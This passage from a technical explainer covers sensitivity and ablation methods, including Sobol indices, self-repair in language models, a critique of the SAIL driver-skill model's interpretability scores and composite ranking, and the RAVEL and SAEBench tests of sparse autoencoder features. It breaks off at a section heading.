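Ablation removes the information in a slice by replacing the slice with zero, an average or a value from an unrelated example. For the toy driver with a steering slice of $-1$ and a gaze slice of 0.5, replacing the steering slice with its average, 0, moves the steering measure from $-0.75$ to 0.25, a change of 1. Replacing the gaze slice with its average instead moves the measure to $-1$, a change of 0.25. The ratio of these changes is 4, but it would be 0 for a driver whose steering slice was already average.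 Averaging the changes over all drivers before dividing brings the ratio back to 2.

The same experiment can run in reverse. *reward-lens* (2026), a paper on a software library for inspecting models that score AI responses, distinguishes noising from denoising. Noising corrupts one part of an intact model to test whether that part is necessary, while denoising restores one part of a corrupted model to test whether it is sufficient. The two tests agree for an additive decoder like the toy model, but they can disagree completely when slices interact.

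### How interactions hide influence

Suppose a behaviour is the product of two slices, $y = z_1 z_2$, and both slices are zero for the average driver. Raising either slice to 1 on its own leaves $y$ at 0, because the other is still zero, but raising both to 1 gives $y = 1$. The gradients at the starting point are also zero, since $\partial y/\partial z_1 = z_2$ and $\partial y/\partial z_2 = z_1$. A researcher who changes one slice at a time from this point would conclude that neither slice matters, although together they determine $y$ completely.

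The next table compares this product with a sum and with a backup arrangement, in which the larger slice determines the behaviour. Both slices are 1 in the intact model and 0 in the corrupted one:

| Behaviour | Effect of restoring one slice | Effect of removing one slice | Effect of removing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| $z_1 + z_2$ | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| $z_1 z_2$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $\max(z_1, z_2)$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |

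Restoring one slice misses the product, and removing one slice misses the backup. Only the sum gives the same result both ways.

Testing from many starting points helps. In the product model, swapping $z_1$ between real drivers changes $y$ by the difference in $z_1$ times the driver's own $z_2$, which is rarely zero. Swapping $z_2$ has the same average effect, so the RIR is 1, which is correct because neither slice dominates.

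Researchers who study computer simulations have long warned against testing from a single baseline. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, reviewed highly cited papers and found that many still changed one input at a time. They attribute this partly to convenience, since any change in the output must come from the one input that moved. They picture the possible inputs as a cube. Changing one input at a time from the centre never leaves the largest sphere that fits inside the cube. In three dimensions the sphere fills about half of the cube, but in ten it fills only 0.25 per cent. For six subskills, the figure is 8 per cent. *Time-dependent global sensitivity analysis of the Doyle-Fuller-Newman model* (2025), a study of a battery simulation, points out that even these percentages overstate the coverage, because the tests follow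 only a few lines through the sphere.

### Sobol indices

Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, need no baseline. All the slices vary at once, and the indices divide up the resulting variance in the measure. Mohammadi, Challenor and Prieur (2022), in *Variance-based global sensitivity analysis of numerical models using R*, give the two that researchers use most. Writing $z_{\sim k}$ for all the slices except $k$, they are:

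$$S_k = \frac{\text{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[y \mid z_k]\big)}{\text{Var}(y)}, \qquad S_{Tk} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\text{Var}(y \mid z_{\sim k})\big]}{\text{Var}(y)}$$

The first-order index $S_k$ is the share of the variance that fixing slice $k$ would remove, on average. The total-order index $S_{Tk}$ is the share that would remain after fixing everything else. If the slices are independent, $S_{Tk} - S_k$ is the share that slice $k$ produces through interactions.

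The toy model has no interactions, so the two indices agree. For the steering measure, both are 0.8 for the steering slice and 0.2 for the gaze slice. Sobol ratios and RIRs are not interchangeable, because variance squares the effects. The Sobol ratio is 4 for the steering measure and 25 for the gaze measure, while the corresponding RIRs are 2 and 5.

For the product $y = z_1 z_2$, with independent slices of mean 0 and variance 1, the two indices are as far apart as possible:

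1. Fix $z_1$ at any value $a$. The average of $a z_2$ is 0 whatever $a$ is, so the conditional average never varies and $S_1 = 0$.
2. Fix $z_2$ at $b$ instead. The variance of $b z_1$ is $b^2$, which averages 1 over the possible values of $b$. The variance of $y$ is also 1, so $S_{T1} = 1$.
3. By symmetry, $S_2 = 0$ and $S_{T2} = 1$.

All of the variance comes from the interaction, which the first-order index misses, as the single-baseline test did. Researchers therefore need the total-order index to rule out influence. A less extreme case is the Ishigami function, a standard test function whose third input only changes how strongly the first input affects the output. Mohammadi and colleagues list a first-order index of 0 and a total-order index of 0.244 for the third input.

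Swaps already provide the data for the total-order index. Owen, Dick and Chen (2013), in *Higher order Sobol' indices*, give an identity that, for independent slices, amounts to

$$S_{Tk} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(\Delta_k y)^2\big]}{2\,\text{Var}(y)}$$

where $\Delta_k y$ is the change after replacing slice $k$ with an independent draw. The identity also shows that the consistency score from Shu and colleagues is a Sobol index. Consistency replaces everything except one slice and subtracts the normalised squared change from 1. With independent slices, what is left is the share of variance that the slice produces on its own, and so consistency and the first-order index are both 0.80 for steering.

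The usual sampling scheme estimates both indices for $d$ inputs with $N(d+2)$ runs of the model. Six slices and $N = 1{,}000$ starting codes require 8,000 decoded laps, which is feasible for a neural decoder. The method also works with large inputs. *Look at the Variance!* (Fel, Cadène and colleagues, 2021) used it to find which regions of an image, alone or in combination, drive a network's prediction.

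### Networks that compensate for missing parts

The backup arrangement in the table above, where removing one slice has no effect, occurs in real networks. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied a language model with 7 billion parameters. Each layer of such a model adds its output to a running total, which determines the score, or logit, of every candidate next word. They measured how much a layer contributed directly to the top word's logit, then removed the layer and measured how far the logit fell. On 1,209 factual prompts, the logit usually fell by less than the layer's direct contribution, although one would expect it to fall by at least that much because later layers also lose an input.

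When McGrath and colleagues removed one attention layer (a layer that moves information between words), a later attention layer contributed more, and late layers that normally lower the top word's logit lowered it less. At middle layers, these two changes together made up for about 70 per cent of the loss.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found the same for individual attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer, in several families of models and on ordinary text. The paper defines self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the head's direct contribution. If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the other parts have restored 0.3, and ablation measures only 40 per cent of the head's contribution. The amount of repair varied greatly from word to word, and sometimes the model did better without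 the head. Perhaps 30 per cent of the repair came from a step that rescales the running total to a standard size. Removing a part usually makes the total smaller, so the rescaling amplifies whatever remains.

Compensation can change which parts look important. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) compared noising and denoising for the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, on sentences where the model must work out which of two people receives something. Restoring one head in a corrupted run improved the result by 2.575, more than restoring any other head. Corrupting the same head in an intact run lowered it by only 0.294, the twelfth-largest drop. Four backup heads ranked between 4th and 12th by denoising but between 15th and 128th by noising. Denoising made different mistakes, scoring heads near zero if they are useful only when other heads are working.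 Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the two methods agree when effects are additive, as in the toy driver model.

The rest of the network may not be reacting to the damage. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that the parts that seem to compensate were already opposing the ablated part, and that ablation only removes what was offsetting them. The paper tested four language models that judged statements true or false. In each, one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues changed the signal in these neurons in steps, from its normal value to its value for the opposite verdict, and measured what later parts contributed. The contributions of 68 of the 81 later parts changed roughly linearly with the signal, and 52 of those 68 opposed it. The contribution of a backup that switches on would stay flat and then rise.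 The evidence covers one task with a one-word answer, so it doesn't rule out true backups elsewhere.

Their account also explains some of the noise in ablation results. Replacing a signal with zero or an average changes it by a different amount for each prompt. Similarly, replacing a steering slice with the average changes a novice's code a lot and a middling driver's hardly at all. Researchers should therefore report how far they moved a slice as well as the effect, and preferably test changes of several sizes.

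These experiments removed parts of language models rather than slices of a code, but a driver decoder could behave similarly if two slices both carried general experience and the decoder could use either. Ablating one slice would still correctly predict what happens to a lap when that slice changes, because any compensation is part of the model's behavior. But it would understate how much the intact model relies on that slice, and a researcher would have to ablate both slices together to find out.

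### The three scores when skills are correlated

The toy slices have been independent so far. Now let the steering and gaze slices have a correlation of 0.8 across drivers, and leave the decoder alone. The response matrix contains only the decoder's coefficients, so it does not change. The influence ratios are still 2 and 5, and the TCI values are still 0.83 and 0.67. (If the researcher divides each measure by its standard deviation, the correlation does shift the TCI values slightly, from 0.82 and 0.69 to 0.80 and 0.71.)

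The Alignment Ratio does change, because it uses the association between each slice and each measure across drivers. The R² for a slice and a measure is their squared covariance divided by the product of their variances, and each slice still has variance 1. For the steering measure, $y_1 = z_1 + 0.5z_2$:

$$\text{Var}(y_1) = 1 + 0.25 + 2(0.5)(0.8) = 2.05$$
$$R^2(z_1,y_1) = \frac{(1 + 0.5 \times 0.8)^2}{2.05} = 0.956, \qquad R^2(z_2,y_1) = \frac{(0.8 + 0.5)^2}{2.05} = 0.824$$

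For the gaze measure, $y_2 = 0.2z_1 + z_2$:

$$\text{Var}(y_2) = 0.04 + 1 + 2(0.2)(0.8) = 1.36$$
$$R^2(z_1,y_2) = \frac{(0.2 + 0.8)^2}{1.36} = 0.735, \qquad R^2(z_2,y_2) = \frac{(0.2 \times 0.8 + 1)^2}{1.36} = 0.989$$

Each slice's ratio divides its R² with its own measure by its R² with the other:

$$\text{AR}_1 = \frac{0.956}{0.735} = 1.30, \qquad \text{AR}_2 = \frac{0.989}{0.824} = 1.20, \qquad \text{AR} = 1.25$$

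With independent slices, the Alignment Ratio was 12.8. The drop says nothing about how well a coach can control the model.

Correlation also makes the Alignment Ratio worse at detecting a faulty decoder. Suppose the decoder had its connections crossed, so that $y_1 = 0.5z_1 + z_2$ and $y_2 = z_1 + 0.2z_2$. Each slice would then mainly control the wrong skill:

| Score (mean over both subskills) | Independent slices | Correlation 0.8 | Correlation 0.8, crossed decoder |
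|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Ratio | 12.8 | 1.25 | 0.80 |
| Targeted Change Index | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Relative Influence Ratio | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0.35 |

When skills are correlated, crossing the connections lowers the Alignment Ratio only from 1.25 to 0.80, a difference that chance could easily hide in a small sample. If the slices were independent, the same fault would lower it from 12.8 to 0.13. The RIR falls to a tenth of its value in both cases.

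Sobol indices can fall on either side of this divide, depending on how a researcher samples the codes. If the researcher recombines slices independently, as swaps do, the indices for steering remain 0.8 and 0.2. If the researcher uses the drivers' codes as they are, the first-order indices become the R² values above, 0.956 and 0.824, which add up to well over 1. Mohammadi and colleagues show the same problem for a plain sum of two inputs with correlation $\rho$, where each index is $(1+\rho)/2$. They recommend Shapley values, which average what each input adds over every order of including the inputs and always add up to 1. In the toy model, these would divide the steering variance 0.57 to 0.43, but this division still reflects the correlation between the skills as well as the decoder.

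### Reading the scores together

None of the three scores has an agreed threshold for a good result, so in the table below "high" means well above the neutral value and "low" means close to it or below. The neutral value is 1 for the two ratios and $1/K$ for the TCI. Each row describes one subskill and its slice. Alignment here compares the code with behaviour recorded from real people, while selectivity and influence come from the decoder's output.

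| Alignment | Selectivity | Influence | What the combination implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | The slice describes the skill and works as its main control. |
| High | High | Low | Changing the slice has few side effects, but other slices affect the behaviour as much or more. |
| High | Low | High | The slice is the main control for its behaviour, but the decoder also uses it for others. |
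| High | Low | Low | The slice is useful for assessing people but not for simulating changes in this skill. |
| Low | High | High | Control works. The skills may be correlated across people, or the recorded measure may be a poor proxy. |
| Low | High | Low | The slice has a clean but relatively weak effect and says little that is specific to its skill. |
| Low | Low | High | The slice may hold a general ability that drives several behaviours, including its own. |
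| Low | Low | Low | The code may mix the skills, or training may have put this skill in another slice. |

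## The three scores applied to a model of human skill

Schrum and colleagues at Toyota Research Institute published their driver model, SAIL (Skill Abstraction with Interpretable Latents), in August 2026. They scored it and several rival models on the Alignment Ratio, the Targeted Change Index (TCI) and the Relative Influence Ratio (RIR), first for racing drivers and then for baseball batters.

### How SAIL represents a person

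SAIL gives each person one code and uses it for all of that person's laps, to capture lasting skill and leave out the luck or tiredness of a particular lap. The decoder produces a lap by blending a novice driving pattern with an expert one, using weights it computes from the code. Each element of the lap has its own weight, so a driver can be close to the expert at one corner and close to the novice at the next. If the expert pattern has a speed of 100 km/h at some point and the novice pattern has 60 km/h, a weight of 0.75 on the expert gives 90 km/h.

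Training on ordinary laps has three goals. The predicted lap should match the real one. A second network estimates behavioural measures from the predicted lap, and these should match the person's actual measures. Another network should be able to recover the code from the predicted lap, which makes the decoder more likely to use the code.

In a swap step, the loss covers only the measure for the swapped subskill. Swapping every slice in turn can still make the slices selective, but Shu and colleagues' proof of this assumes that the output determines every factor exactly. A lap doesn't determine exactly how a driver did on a written test, so selectivity isn't guaranteed for SAIL and needs to be checked.

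### The drivers and the batters

Of the 95 racing drivers, 70 drove at least ten laps of a single track, and the other 25 drove four laps on each of four tracks, for a total of 1,545 laps. The six subskills are vehicle handling, gaze control, know-how, control inputs, physical ability and perceptual ability.

Most of these subskills and their measures come from an earlier project. In *A Data-Driven Framework for Skill Representation*, Schrum, Morgan and colleagues (2025) interviewed three professional coaches and grouped the skills the coaches mentioned into six categories. One category is "mental" skill, such as coping with stress; SAIL has control inputs instead. They tested nine novices and nine experienced drivers. The measures included grip strength, a multiple-choice test, the spread of a driver's gaze, a slalom between cones, and a task in which drivers had half a second to judge which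 of two cars was better placed on the track. The experienced drivers did better on every measure in the analysis.

That result makes the measures useful for telling novices from experts, but it also makes the subskills hard to tell apart, because measures that all improve with experience will be correlated. To estimate how strongly, suppose half the drivers are novices and half are experts, and the measures are unrelated within each group. If the groups differ by $d$ standard deviations on a measure, its correlation with group membership is $d/\sqrt{d^2+4}$, and the correlation between two measures is the product of their correlations with group membership. The reported differences were 2.1 for gaze spread and 2.2 for one of the perceptual tasks, which gives $0.72 \times 0.74 = 0.54$. The correlation for SAIL's 95 drivers is probably different, since they include people of intermediate skill,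 but it is unlikely to be near zero.

The baseball dataset is much smaller, with 74 swings by 13 players from a semi-professional team, recorded with motion capture as they hit balls from a tee or a pitching machine. A coach chose the best player to define the expert pattern and named three subskills: passing momentum from one part of the body to the next, briefly steadying the pelvis, and slowing the front thigh. To enlarge the dataset, Schrum and colleagues made synthetic players by stretching the recordings in time, rescaling them and adding noise. The synthetic players help with training but provide no evidence about new people. They can also make the results look too precise if versions of the same player appear in both the training and test data.

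### What the scores show

The comparison includes two reduced versions of SAIL, one without swaps and one without either swaps or blending. It also includes four other models. The β-VAE and a plain autoencoder (AE) learn to reconstruct laps, while SimCLR learns to give similar codes to laps by the same person. AE-LC is an autoencoder with added constraints that tie its code to the behavioural measures. The main results are below, with standard errors in brackets:

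| Score | SAIL | SAIL without swaps | β-VAE | AE-LC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Ratio, racing | 3.25 (0.79) | 1.24 (0.08) | 1.12 (0.11) | 2.40 (0.17) |
| TCI, racing | 0.93 (0.06) | 0.89 (0.10) | 0.63 (0.03) | 0.63 (0.03) |
| RIR, racing | 2.11 (0.46) | 1.76 (0.19) | 1.86 (0.23) | 1.56 (0.28) |
| Alignment Ratio, baseball | 0.758 (0.025) | 0.416 (0.023) | 0.046 (0.052) | 0.724 (0.029) |
| TCI, baseball | 0.146 (0.019) | 0.139 (0.013) | 0.140 (0.021) | 0.144 (0.023) |
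| RIR, baseball | 1.244 (0.054) | 1.129 (0.177) | 0.731 (0.267) | 1.122 (0.072) |

SAIL has the highest value in every row. Schrum and colleagues conclude that removing the swaps substantially reduces all three scores, and that swap training is therefore the main source of meaningful subskills. The table supports this only for alignment. In racing, removing the swaps lowers the Alignment Ratio by 2.01, about two and a half times the standard error of the difference (treating the two errors as independent). In baseball, the drop is about ten times its standard error.

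The TCI falls by only 0.04 in racing, which is less than the standard error of either value. The RIR falls by 0.35, which is less than SAIL's standard error of 0.46. The baseball differences in these two scores are also well within the noise. Swaps might still affect control. The models were tested on the same splits of the data, so comparing them split by split might reveal a consistent difference that isn't visible from the separate standard errors. The published table doesn't include that comparison.

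The swaps were meant to make the slices controllable, but the clear improvement is in how well an observer can read them. One explanation is that the swaps also serve as labels. Of the training goals described above, only the swap loss treats one slice differently from another. Without it, SAIL has no training signal for which slice should hold gaze and which should hold steering, so we would expect an Alignment Ratio near 1. Schrum and colleagues also describe the version without swaps as trained only to predict behaviour, so it may have lost the supervision from the measures as well. A better comparison would keep a label on each slice and remove only the swaps.

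AE-LC comes closest to this, since it learns from the measures and has no swaps. Schrum and colleagues take its lower scores as a sign that supervision by the measures is not enough. SAIL clearly leads on TCI in racing, 0.93 against 0.63, but it still scores 0.89 without swaps, so something other than the swaps must account for most of that lead. AE-LC also has no novice and expert patterns to blend, and it pools codes computed for each lap, whereas SAIL learns a single code per person. On alignment, SAIL and AE-LC differ by only about one standard error in both sports.

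The other models are weak baselines for alignment. *On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data* (2020) reports on 4,260 models and finds that methods such as the β-VAE, which rely on a preference for independent code dimensions, fail to separate factors that are correlated in the data. Driving skills are probably correlated, and the β-VAE is not given the measures, so a ratio of 1.12 is not surprising.

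A model can predict a driver's laps well and describe the driver consistently even if its slices hardly correspond to subskills. In racing, SAIL's prediction error was 2.75 with and without swaps, and 5.05 without blending. On a track absent from training, the errors were 6.37 with swaps, 6.50 without them and 12.77 without blending. When Schrum and colleagues estimated the codes from different laps by the same driver, the codes were also almost identical, with a similarity of 0.995 with or without swaps.

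### When the test resembles the training

SAIL trains on both swaps and the behavioural measures. The TCI also tests it on swaps, and the Alignment Ratio is used to check whether a slice is right against the same behavioural measures. The scores still have value, since a coach wants swaps to work and it makes sense to train for them and then check the result. But high scores show that training achieved its goal on these measures. They don't by themselves show that the slices capture the subskills.

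If the gaze slice learned to predict only the spread of a driver's gaze, its alignment score would be excellent, but it would be of little use to a coach who cares about looking ahead. The 2025 project has several measures for most subskills, so a researcher could test for this problem by training the model on one measure and scoring alignment on another. For vehicle handling, the model could be trained on the slalom and scored on a drill that involves circling a cone. For perception, it could be trained on the still-image task and tested on videos that stop before a manoeuvre is complete.

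The overlap also biases the comparison between models. In racing, SAIL and AE-LC, which both train on the measures, have the two highest Alignment Ratios. The other five models score between 1.05 and 1.73.

### Missing formulas and the puzzle in baseball

Schrum and colleagues omit the formulas and chance levels for the three scores, and do not explain how they assigned slices to models that have none, such as the β-VAE. This choice could greatly affect the results. With six subskills, there are 720 ways to pair six slices of the code with six names, and a random pairing gets one right on average. A model that separated the skills perfectly could get a poor Alignment Ratio because its slices had the wrong names. If the researchers chose the best of the 720 pairings, the search would raise even a useless code's score.

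The baseball alignment scores are hard to interpret without a formula. If the score is a plain ratio, as its name suggests, a value below 1 means that slices predict the other measures better than their own. SAIL's 0.758, the best of the seven scores, would then be a failure. The β-VAE's 0.046 would be even stranger, because its slices would have to predict the wrong measures about 20 times as well as the right ones. Even mixing the skills or naming the slices at random would give ratios around 1.

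The baseball score may instead be a difference: the association with a slice's own measure minus the average association with the others. The neutral value would then be 0, which fits the results for the β-VAE (0.046, standard error 0.052) and SimCLR (0.087, standard error 0.074), and SAIL's 0.758 would be a strong result. But a difference between two ordinary R² values or correlations can't reach SAIL's racing score of 3.25, so the two sports would need different formulas. Alternatively, the associations may be R² values on new data, which are negative when predictions are worse than guessing the average. Negative values would make the ratios meaningless. This could easily happen with 13 players, though the ratios would then probably vary more than the small standard errors suggest.

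The TCI has a similar problem. In baseball, all seven models score between 0.128 and 0.146, far below 0.33, the neutral value for three measures. The calculation may cover more than three features of the swing. With seven, equal movement would give 0.143, and every model would be at about chance. Whatever the formula, the score doesn't distinguish between the models, because the gap between the best and the worst is smaller than SAIL's standard error.

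### Adding the scores together

Schrum and colleagues also combine the three scores into an overall interpretability score. For each score, they rescale the results so that the worst model in the comparison gets 0 and the best gets 1, and then add up the three rescaled values. For a model with raw score $x$, the rescaling is

$$x' = \frac{x - x_{\min}}{x_{\max} - x_{\min}}$$

where the minimum and maximum are taken over the models compared. In racing, SAIL without swaps has an Alignment Ratio of 1.24, on a scale that runs from 1.05 to 3.25, so it gets $0.19/2.20 = 0.09$. It gets 0.92 for the TCI and 0.36 for the RIR, which makes a total of 1.37.

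A model that is best on all three scores must get exactly 3. Applying the rule to the published scores gives these totals:

| Model | Racing, published | Racing, recomputed | Baseball, published | Baseball, recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAIL | 3.0 | 3.00 | 2.85 | 3.00 |
| SAIL without swaps | 1.37 | 1.37 | 1.82 | 1.91 |
| SAIL without swaps or blending | 0.81 | 0.81 | 1.08 | 1.09 |
| SimCLR | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
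| β-VAE | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| AE | 0.78 | 0.78 | 1.68 | 1.73 |
| AE-LC | 1.20 | 0.99 | 2.46 | 2.60 |

The racing totals agree, apart from rounding, for every model except AE-LC. AE-LC's total would be 1.20 if its TCI were 0.73 instead of the published 0.63, so one of the two numbers may be a typing error.

In baseball, most of the published totals don't match the rule, but it would reproduce all seven to within 0.02 if the β-VAE's TCI were about 0.149 instead of 0.140. The β-VAE would then have the highest TCI in baseball instead of SAIL. The difference is far too small to matter in itself, but it would contradict the claim that SAIL is consistently the best. SAIL has the highest total in both sports either way.

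The baseball totals also show how rescaling can magnify noise. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) warns that rescaling widens the range of any indicator whose values lie close together, which increases its effect on the total. The baseball TCI values span only 0.018, so a difference of 0.01 is worth 0.56 points. In racing, where they span 0.48, the same difference is worth 0.02 points. The weight of a given difference therefore depends on how far apart the models are, even though the sum appears to weight the three scores equally. In *A sensitivity analysis of composite indicators*, Kelemen, Szabó and colleagues (2024) found that such hidden weights can change published country rankings. When they varied only the minimum and maximum of each scale in two well-known indices, some countries changed places.

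A model's total also depends on which other models are in the comparison. With all seven racing models, the recomputed totals put AE-LC (0.99) ahead of the β-VAE (0.95) and SimCLR (0.84). Without SAIL, the order reverses, with SimCLR at 1.47, the β-VAE at 1.46 and AE-LC at 1.41. SAIL's high Alignment Ratio and its lead on the RIR had stretched both scales, the RIR's by a larger proportion. Removing SAIL therefore gave more weight to the RIR, on which AE-LC is the worst of all.

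Averaging ranks instead of rescaled scores would not solve this. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) averaged language models' ranks on accuracy, speed and output length in 57 school and university subjects. In 44 of the subjects, adding a third model could reverse the order of two others. Fixing the endpoints of each scale would keep a model's total the same when another model is added, but the endpoints would still act as hidden weights, so it is safer to compare models on each score separately.

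### Evidence from coaching

Two other tests use information that SAIL did not train on. In the first, Schrum and colleagues added SAIL's code to an existing model that predicts what a driving coach will tell a student and when. They computed the code from the student's previous four laps and tested the model on students it had not seen. They report two versions of the F1 score, one that weights each kind of instruction by how common it is and one (macro F1) that counts every kind equally:

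| Information about the student | Weighted F1 | Macro F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.541 | 0.504 | 0.538 |
| Recent lap times | 0.573 | 0.520 | 0.567 |
| SAIL code | 0.595 | 0.537 | 0.589 |

The code improved weighted F1 by 10 per cent over no information. Lap times alone gave about 60 per cent of that improvement, significantly less than the code ($p = 0.025$).

The result shows that the code contains useful information about students beyond their speed. It doesn't show that this information is divided into subskills, because the prediction model received the whole code. A thoroughly mixed code could work just as well, since a neural network can learn to undo the mixing.

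Beating lap times as a predictor of coaching does not require six separate skills either. The test used two sets of coaching data with 38 drivers in all, and one of the sets shows that lap time can be a poor measure of skill. *SimCoachCorpus* (Sumner, Gopinath and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 drivers who had the same professional coach with 14 who practised alone. On their final laps, the coached drivers were slightly slower, at 100 seconds against 96, but they spent 10 per cent of the time off the track, compared with 17 per cent for the others. A code with one number for speed and one for tidiness might therefore predict coaching better than lap times do.

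The same data would allow a more direct test. Sumner and colleagues sorted about 15,000 of the coach's instructions into six categories: throttle, position on the track, steering, looking ahead, turning and braking. These don't match SAIL's subskills one for one, but looking ahead clearly belongs to gaze, and it makes up 12 per cent of the instructions. If the gaze slice represents gaze, replacing a good student's slice with a poor student's should make the model predict more instructions to look ahead and affect the other categories much less.

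For the second test, a professional coach rated 22 drivers whose data SAIL had not trained on. Schrum and colleagues reduced each driver's code to a single number, its position along the line from the average novice code to the average expert code. The rank correlation between this number and the coach's overall ratings was 0.81 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.56 to 0.94). This is good evidence that SAIL can estimate overall skill. But the calculation discards every difference between drivers that doesn't lie along that line. For example, it can't distinguish a driver with strong gaze and weak handling from one with the reverse if the two are equal overall. A model that stored only general ability could get the same result. To test the subskills, the coach would have to rate each one separately, and each slice would have to agree better with the rating for its own subskill than with the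 ratings for the other five.

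## Selective control of features inside language models

People who work with language models face much the same problem as the driving coach. They may want a model to write more positively without changing the topic, or to judge a job application without using the applicant's gender. A language model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes for every word at every layer, take the place of the driver's code. The factors are concepts such as sentiment, tense or the country a city belongs to. The slices are directions in activation space, or features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE).

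Schrum and colleagues decided in advance which slice should hold which subskill. An SAE's features are not assigned to concepts in advance, so a researcher has to find the features that represent a concept before changing them. A selectivity score therefore depends on this search as well as on the features. If steering towards positive sentiment also changes the topic, the SAE may have mixed the two concepts, or the researcher may have picked the wrong features.

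The researcher also has to choose whether to measure the model's output after the change or use an easier method, a probe, which is a simple classifier trained to read a concept from the activations. A probe can succeed even if the concept has no effect on what the model writes. In the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) rank claims about a feature on a six-level scale. A successful probe supports a claim near the bottom, while a claim near the top requires changing the feature and measuring the model's behaviour.

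### RAVEL: changing one fact about a city

Language models encode several attributes of a city such as Paris, including its country, continent and language. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu et al., 2024) tests whether a method can change one of these attributes without changing the others. Its dataset covers five kinds of entity, including 3,552 cities with six attributes each and 928 Nobel laureates with five.

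The test uses interchange interventions, which are swaps in which the new values come from the same model reading a different text. To test a set of features that should carry a city's continent, the researcher proceeds as follows:

1. Keep only the facts that the model already gets right.
2. Give the model a sentence about a donor city, such as "Tokyo is a large city", and record the values of the chosen features.
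3. Give it "Paris is in the continent of", replace the values of those features with Tokyo's, and let the model continue. The answer should change from "Europe" to "Asia".
4. Make the same replacement in a prompt about another attribute, such as "People in Paris speak". The answer should still be "French".
5. Repeat with many cities, prompts and attributes.

Let $E$ be the original city, $E'$ the donor, and $A_E$ the correct value of attribute $A$ for city $E$. For features that should carry $A$, with $n$ attributes in all, the scores are:

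$$\text{Cause}(A) = P(\text{answer about } A \text{ is } A_{E'})$$

$$\text{Iso}(A) = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{B \neq A} P(\text{answer about } B \text{ is still } B_E)$$

$$\text{Disentangle}(A) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\text{Cause}(A) + \text{Iso}(A)\big]$$

The final RAVEL score averages Disentangle over the attributes. Unlike the Targeted Change Index, it does not increase when an effect is selective but too small to change the model's answer, because Cause counts only cases where the donor's value appears in the answer.

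An intervention with no selectivity can still score about 0.5, though. Changing nothing gives a Cause of 0 and an Iso of 1, which average to 0.5. Replacing everything the model has computed about Paris with what it computed about Tokyo would give roughly the reverse, and again about 0.5. A RAVEL score of 0.72 is therefore less impressive than it looks. Scores below 0.5 are possible when the intervention damages the activation so badly that the model loses facts it should have kept.

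RAVEL also penalises some reasonable side effects. If a model infers a city's continent from its country, changing Paris's country to Japan should also change its continent to Asia, but Iso counts the change of continent as a failure. Huang and colleagues accept that a perfect score may be impossible for some pairs of attributes and treat this as information about how the model stores its knowledge.

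To find the features for an attribute, Huang and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict it from the SAE's features and kept those with large enough weights. They searched on half of the entities and reserved a quarter for the final test, so that the features could not succeed merely by fitting particular cities. On Llama2-7B, the best method was a multi-task version of Distributed Alignment Search, which learns directions from the swaps and is trained both to make the intended change and to preserve other attributes. Like SAIL, it trains on the kind of intervention that the test uses, which gives it an advantage over an SAE trained only to reconstruct activations.

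### Removing a concept and checking the probes

*SAEBench*, by Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), is a suite of eight tests for SAEs. It includes a version of RAVEL that trains a mask, a list of yes-or-no choices about which features to swap, and two tests that set features to zero. Karvonen and colleagues argue that zeroing is more demanding than steering, because steering a few features can change a model's behaviour even when many others also carry the concept, but zeroing removes the concept only if the researcher has found all the features that carry it.

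**Spurious correlation removal (SCR)** asks whether removing a few features can cure a probe of a bias:

1. Train a probe to recognise a profession on biased data, where, say, every doctor is a man and everyone else is a woman. The probe can then use gender as a shortcut.
2. Find the $N$ features whose average activation differs most between men and women.
3. Set those features to zero and run the same probe on balanced data, where gender doesn't predict profession.
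4. Compare its accuracy with that of a fair probe, trained on unbiased data.

If $a_{\text{before}}$ and $a_{\text{after}}$ are the biased probe's accuracies before and after the removal, the score is the share of the gap that the removal closes:

$$\text{SCR} = \frac{a_{\text{after}} - a_{\text{before}}}{a_{\text{fair}} - a_{\text{before}}}$$

Suppose the biased probe has an accuracy of 70 per cent and the fair one 95 per cent. If removing ten features raises the biased probe's accuracy to 75 per cent, SCR is 0.2.

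**Targeted probe perturbation (TPP)** uses several classes of the same kind, such as four professions, with a separate probe for each. The researcher finds the $N$ features that matter most to one probe, sets them to zero, and records how much accuracy every probe loses. Let $d_{ij}$ be the loss of probe $j$ after removing the features for class $i$. With $m$ classes:

$$\text{TPP} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big[d_{ii} - \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{j\neq i} d_{ij}\Big]$$

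If removing the features for "nurse" lowers the nurse probe's accuracy by 12 percentage points and that of the other three probes by an average of 2, that class contributes 0.10 to the TPP score. The accuracy drops $d_{ij}$ form a response matrix, and TPP compares entries within a row, as the Targeted Change Index does. But TPP subtracts the entries instead of dividing them, so weak effects score near zero even when they are highly selective.

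SCR and TPP need only stored activations, so they are quick to compute and the language model generates no text during the test. A good score shows that a few features hold most of what the probes use, but not whether the model uses those features in the same way.

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn a small dictionary nested inside larger ones, were slightly worse than the other designs at the usual training goals but substantially better on tests of disentanglement, including RAVEL, SCR and TPP. This conclusion depends on the quality of the tests, which two 2026 papers examined.

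### Comparing trained features with random ones

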